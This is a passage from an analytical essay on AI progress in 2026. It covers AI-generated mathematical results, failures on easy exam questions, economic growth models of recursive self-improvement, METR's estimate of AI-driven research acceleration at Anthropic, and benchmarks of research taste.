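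Researchers had come extremely close to a linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees without random choices. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found an algorithm that takes linear time on average but makes random choices. By 2000 Bernard Chazelle had one without random choices that exceeded linear time by a factor of no more than about four on any network that could exist. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that was provably as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but nobody could work out how fast that was.

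On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The three researchers checked, simplified and clarified those ideas. The practical gain is small because older algorithms were already almost linear, but the problem had been open for decades. If the new algorithm only compares costs, then the 2002 algorithm has always run in linear time too. Because the researchers wrote up a simplified argument, other specialists can learn from it as they would from any other paper.

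### Failures on easy questions

The same generation of models still makes mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 such questions for *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), based on questions that at least one model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly. The average for these five fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question.

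A small error rate is enough to have this effect. Pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, rises with more tries, but the chance that all of them succeed falls. If a model is right 97 percent of the time on each independent try, the chance of five right answers in a row is about 86 percent. This is only an illustration, because some questions are harder for a model than others and so real mistakes are not independent. But it explains how the same kind of model can be good at research mathematics and still slip on easy questions. A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one success. If a model has a 2 percent chance of proving a theorem, 200 attempts will produce a proof about 98 percent of the time, and the checker will discard the failures. Someone who asks a model to carry out 50 steps without checks needs every step to be right, which happens about 22 percent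 of the time if each step is 97 percent reliable.

The exam exaggerates the models' weaknesses in one respect, because Kelly and colleagues chose the kinds of question that models get wrong. People also misread easy questions, so a fair comparison would hold them to the same standard of consistency. But the models' mistakes were partly systematic. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. If a model misreads a picture, it can reason for longer and still start from the wrong facts.

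### Whom the systems have exceeded

| Result | Comparison at the task | Evidence of better judgement | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude and Alpöge together exceeded the whole field. Claude outpaced Alpöge, a leading specialist, in the later stages | Some, such as the length of the chain | Alpöge supplied the starting ideas and guided the work for months |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | The model exceeded the whole field on up to 372 problems | Little, because the problems varied and most attempts failed | Posed the problems, wrote the prompts and did earlier work |
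| Spanning trees | The model exceeded the whole field | Some, since it supplied the main ideas | Checked, simplified and clarified |
| Humanity's First Exam | The best models probably fell short of one careful person | None | Wrote the questions |

A program can solve a problem that nobody had solved without being better than the best person who might have tried. Only a few specialists, for example, may have spent much time on some of the October problems. The Riemann hypothesis and spanning trees are stronger cases of exceeding a whole field because many excellent researchers had worked on them, in the case of the Riemann hypothesis for generations.

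All three mathematical results exceed the designers in the weakest sense, doing better at a task, because the engineers who built these models could not have produced the results themselves. Better judgement is harder to establish. Ashby asked whether a chess machine could choose better than its designer after the same amount of search, and AlphaGo Zero's network did so at Go. Nobody has given a mathematician and a language model the same number of attempts at an open problem, and even ten serious attempts might take a person a whole career.

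Much of the success comes from volume and checking. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems at once, which resembles Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence. According to Williams, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written. If Claude had made one undetected mistake in every 100,000 lines, the proof would have contained 170 mistakes, any of which could have invalidated it. Lean rejects invalid steps, so a somewhat unreliable reasoner can produce a completely reliable proof if it can repair the steps Lean rejects.

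But the models must also have been good at guessing which ideas were promising, even if they needed many more guesses than a person would, because volume alone can't explain the results. A proof with 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, far more than any computer could try. Lean can reject an invalid step, but it can't suggest steps or assess whether a chain of √X theta lifts is worth trying.

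Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. That view is now reasonable for finding proofs of well-defined statements, although a mathematician still guided the most famous proof. Mathematicians also choose which questions to ask, invent theories and explain why results are true, and the evidence that AI has overtaken them in this work is weaker.

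None of these systems comes close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, which by definition far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, which has no equivalent of a proof checker and allows only one attempt.

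## Whether improvements compound

AI already helps improve AI software. For example, AlphaEvolve sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models. I. J. Good expected such gains to keep accelerating, while David Chalmers noted that they could shrink from one generation to the next. Economic models of research show what determines whether the gains accelerate or shrink.

### A model of software that improves itself

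Let S be software efficiency, or how much a fixed amount of computing can accomplish. When S doubles, developers need half as much computing to train an equally capable model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of S = constant × (research effort)^λ × S^(−β)

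The return to effort, λ, is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the pace, and lower if researchers repeat each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate from the same effort halves each time S doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of S lets the same chips do twice as much research, so research effort grows in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so it rises over time if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. This ratio, called the returns parameter, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

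The table shows two cases in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last (2^−0.3) when β = 0.7, and 1.32 times as long (2^0.4) when β = 1.4.

| Doubling of S | β = 0.7 (r ≈ 1.43) | β = 1.4 (r ≈ 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.9 months | 7.9 months |
| Third | 4.0 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth | 0.9 months | 73 months |
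| First ten together | 28 months | 23 years |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 32 months, which is physically impossible. The twentieth doubling would take three and a half days, but training a large model takes weeks or months. Every task also needs some minimum amount of computation, so software can't become more efficient forever.

Progress may stall long before it reaches that minimum. Suppose training has two stages that each cost 50, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting the second stage's cost by a factor of 100 lowers the total from 100 to 50.5, and further work on that stage can save at most another 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that ends this way a growth spurt, and think such spurts are likely because AI will help with some parts of training more than others.

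In the second case, progress never speeds up, but software still becomes about 1,000 times more efficient in 23 years. A value of r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion but still allows a great deal of improvement.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data on AI research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), their central estimates for three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. Values in that range would mean that progress in AI software accelerates, but the data are limited, and the calculation applies only once AI does all the research.

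### Arguments about the returns to intelligence

Before anyone had such estimates, the debate relied on analogies. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission triggers fewer than one other on average and grows if it triggers more. His main evidence that the returns are strong comes from human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and natural selection produced the difference in a few million years through the same blind process as before. He argues that if each step up in intelligence were much harder than the last, evolution should have needed far more brain tissue or far more time.

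Human evolution is evidence that modest changes to a brain can have large effects. It is weaker evidence about whether improvements compound, because natural selection did not become a better designer as its products became more intelligent. Language and culture may also have been gains that a species can make only once.

Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. On a broad view, Turing's design ability was only a little greater, but he could help to design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Chalmers therefore thinks that a 10 percent gain in intelligence could lead to a gain of more than 10 percent in the next generation. But Turing also had an excellent education and lived at the right time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence.

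The philosopher David Thorstad argues against strong returns from self-improvement in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in fields such as chess.

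Ideas for improving chips got harder to find, but not fast enough to rule out accelerating progress. Cunningham and colleagues show that when growth is steady, the return to research, r, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips doubled about four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so r was around 5. Chip progress did not accelerate uncontrollably because denser chips did not increase the number of chip researchers in proportion. AI researchers that run on chips could remove that restriction, although returns in chipmaking are weak evidence about returns in AI software.

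Progress in chess looks linear or exponential depending on the scale. Ratings have risen steadily, but every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning.

### Why clever people do not bootstrap themselves

The AI researcher François Chollet raised a different objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argues that if intelligence were enough to produce greater intelligence, some exceptionally clever person should have started the process already, but most people with extremely high test scores lead fairly ordinary lives. Chollet concludes that circumstances limit people's achievements more than their brains do, and that intelligence grows mainly through civilisation as a whole.

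The failure of brain training to produce far transfer is weak evidence about whether machines can compound their gains, because people can't edit their own capacity. A neuroscientist who understood memory better than anyone else still could not double the number of partial products she can hold in mind. In the growth model, her discoveries would raise S but not her research effort, so progress would not accelerate even if r were 5. An AI developer, by contrast, can enlarge a network, run thousands of copies of it or change how it learns.

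The human evidence is more useful as a warning that higher test scores may not reflect broader ability. People who practised the n-back task got better at that task, and a model trained on automatically scored problems could likewise improve at those problems without getting better at choosing what to research. Whether this happens has to be tested on machines, since people and neural networks learn differently.

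Improvements in human methods have compounded, though. Probability theory made randomised trials useful, and the trials improved medicine, without any change in the human brain. Chollet accepts that science improves its own tools, but he thinks its progress has been roughly steady despite exponential growth in the number of scientists. His claim is hard to assess because there is no agreed scale for scientific progress.

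### Whether computing power would become the bottleneck

The growth model with fixed chips assumes that more thinking is enough. AI researchers also have to run experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers can replace one input with another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the condition for runaway growth in three cases:

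- **σ above 1.** Careful thought can replace experiments. Growth runs away if r is above 1, as in the simple model.
- **σ equal to 1.** Thought can partly replace experiments. If computing has a share γ in research, growth runs away only if (1 − γ) × r is above 1.
- **σ below 1.** Thought eventually achieves nothing more without extra experiments. Growth runs away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

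In the intermediate case, where γ is 0.45, r has to be above about 1.8 for progress to accelerate. The example with r = 1.43 then slows instead of accelerating, with each doubling taking about 1.1 times as long as the last. If Ho and Whitfill's estimates describe the return to research effort as a whole, only the top of their range would be high enough.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations of a company in a particular year. The idea is to see how companies change their mix of staff and computing when the relative prices change. The answer depends on what one takes researchers to be buying:

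| What researchers need besides labour | Estimate of σ | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in general | 2.58 | Thought can replace computing |
| Experiments near the size of the best current models | −0.10 | Thought can't replace experiments |

The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Both estimates rely on the fact that the companies' spending on computing rose relative to their spending on staff. The first estimate considers the price of a unit of computing, which became much cheaper compared with salaries, so the companies seem to have been replacing labour with computing. The second considers the price of an experiment near full size, which became more expensive because models grew so quickly. The companies kept paying for these experiments, as if they could not do without them.

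The data aren't enough to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much computing for research as for training its models. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went into final training runs. The definitions may differ, but the gap is very large. The later paper, which Whitfill and Wu helped to write, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

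### Progress at Anthropic

The most direct measurement of a speed-up so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

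They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
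| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 percent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well.

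METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also make the later rate look more impressive.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, the 80 percent estimate implies progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

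Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and said where redactions mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement more than usual.

Anthropic's own public estimate, in its August risk report, was lower, at less than a factor of two, but according to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

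### How much faster the researchers are

Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what this meant for their research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard model puts the increase in their output at

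8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

Kwa settled on an estimate of about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same thing, the estimate falls to about two. Research also depends on computing. If computing has a share of 0.45, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's doubling to estimate how much research labour must have increased. Models improve through better algorithms and more training computing. If the two used to contribute equally and computing keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement. If experiments and labour matter equally in finding better algorithms, that threefold speed-up takes nine times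 as much labour. Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold increase in labour, rising to perhaps tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

This is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Kwa is cautious about such reports because, in an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

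Cotra concludes that progress could compound extremely quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same arithmetic can also support scepticism. If making researchers ten times as productive only doubles the rate of progress, the returns to more research labour are modest, and the next doubling will need a much larger increase in productivity.

### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

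If experiments are the bottleneck, one way around it is to choose them better. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes a test of this ability. A model receives one of eight open-ended AI research problems and designs experiments, which a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs. The model then draws conclusions from the results. Its score is the computing time an expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needs to match it, so a model that takes 20 hours of computing to match an expert's 40 scores 2.

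Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37, in a comparison with the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts. It cost about one thirtieth as much as the average expert attempt. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

However, the final quality of the models' results has kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no such change. Both trends can be true if results improve slowly towards the end of a project, because a slightly better researcher then reaches the expert's level much sooner. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip or the equivalent, which is far less computing than an experiment on a leading model uses. TasteVal is good evidence that models can save computing on small experiments, but it doesn't show whether small experiments can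 replace large ones.

TasteVal also gives the model the problem to work on. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* identifies choosing problems as the main part of research that still depends on people. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, AI has advanced a long way in carrying out research but remains limited in setting its direction. They divide that limitation into difficulty judging whether a proposal is good, which a better verifier would help with, and difficulty deciding what is worth judging.

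Several tests support Anthropic's account:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The model Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. They estimate that human researchers would agree on 77 percent.
- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.
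- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals in four areas of computing research with the papers that people went on to publish. The AI agents fell well short of the human community. Their main difficulty was turning a direction into a concrete approach, more than finding the direction.

All three use human choices as the standard, so a model with better but unusual taste would score badly. *IdeaTaste* also suggests that choosing a direction is only part of the difficulty.

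Even a small amount of remaining human work could greatly limit the speed of research. If people must do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast. Running more copies of the AI doesn't raise that limit, but reducing the human share to a twentieth doubles it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a growth model, in which better technology both makes AI research cheaper to run and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Compounding could therefore continue for some time if AI keeps taking over tasks quickly enough.

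### A one-off speed-up or a self-sustaining one

Progress can speed up even if improvements don't compound. Suppose λ is 1, β is 1.4, and growth in staff and computing doubles S every year. Suppose also that AI doubles research effort once and gives no further help. The growth rate doubles immediately, but it is only 23 percent above the old rate after one year and 8 percent above it after two, because researchers have used up the easy ideas sooner. If β is 0.7, the effect lasts longer, but the rate is still only 23 percent higher after two years.

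If Anthropic's progress really has stayed twice as fast for a year, AI's help has probably been growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with no change in the trend, could explain the released models alone, but that Anthropic's unreleased models count against this. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well, which would be a smaller acceleration than METR's main figure.

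Self-sustaining acceleration is a higher standard, because progress would have to keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. Both have kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but its figures don't show what would happen without any growth.

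Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether improvements compound before METR's report appeared. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent since coding agents launched. That is below the threshold, but it has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will reach 15 percent soon.

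Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He credits the model of Cunningham and colleagues in his chart, but their own figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough, so the estimate depends heavily on the model's inputs. Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's results from unreleased models weaken the case that progress isn't accelerating at all, but they are compatible with a loop still too weak to sustain itself.

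Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that models will become central to AI development but expects friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential. Lambert argues that the more agents a company uses, the more they repeat each other's work, which means a low λ in the growth model. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, even in the favourable case of β = 0.7. Lambert also thinks that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can improve one score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together, and much of the difficulty in post-training is gaining the last few percent without making the model worse at something else.

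Progress at Anthropic has sped up since Lambert wrote in March. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lambert also expected a year or more of rapid progress, so the disagreement is mostly about what happens afterwards. Repetition also matters less if AI makes each researcher faster than if it only adds more researchers. Cotra compares working faster to living ten days for every day that passes outside, which hiring more people could not achieve.

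Lambert's point about narrowness is harder to answer, because METR measured well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI's progress could accelerate in improving algorithms but not in most other work. A model might find faster training methods every month and still get no better at running a business, if getting better at that depends on data that better algorithms can't supply.

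Improvements could also compound through investment in hardware. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make the next models more capable. This loop can continue even if r is below 1, but it is slower because companies have to build factories, power stations and data centres. The two loops together could be self-sustaining even if the software loop alone is not.

To tell these possibilities apart, outsiders would need to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how much staff and computing power went into the improvements, and what share of the advances came from AI. METR saw some of this information at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of its bottlenecks.
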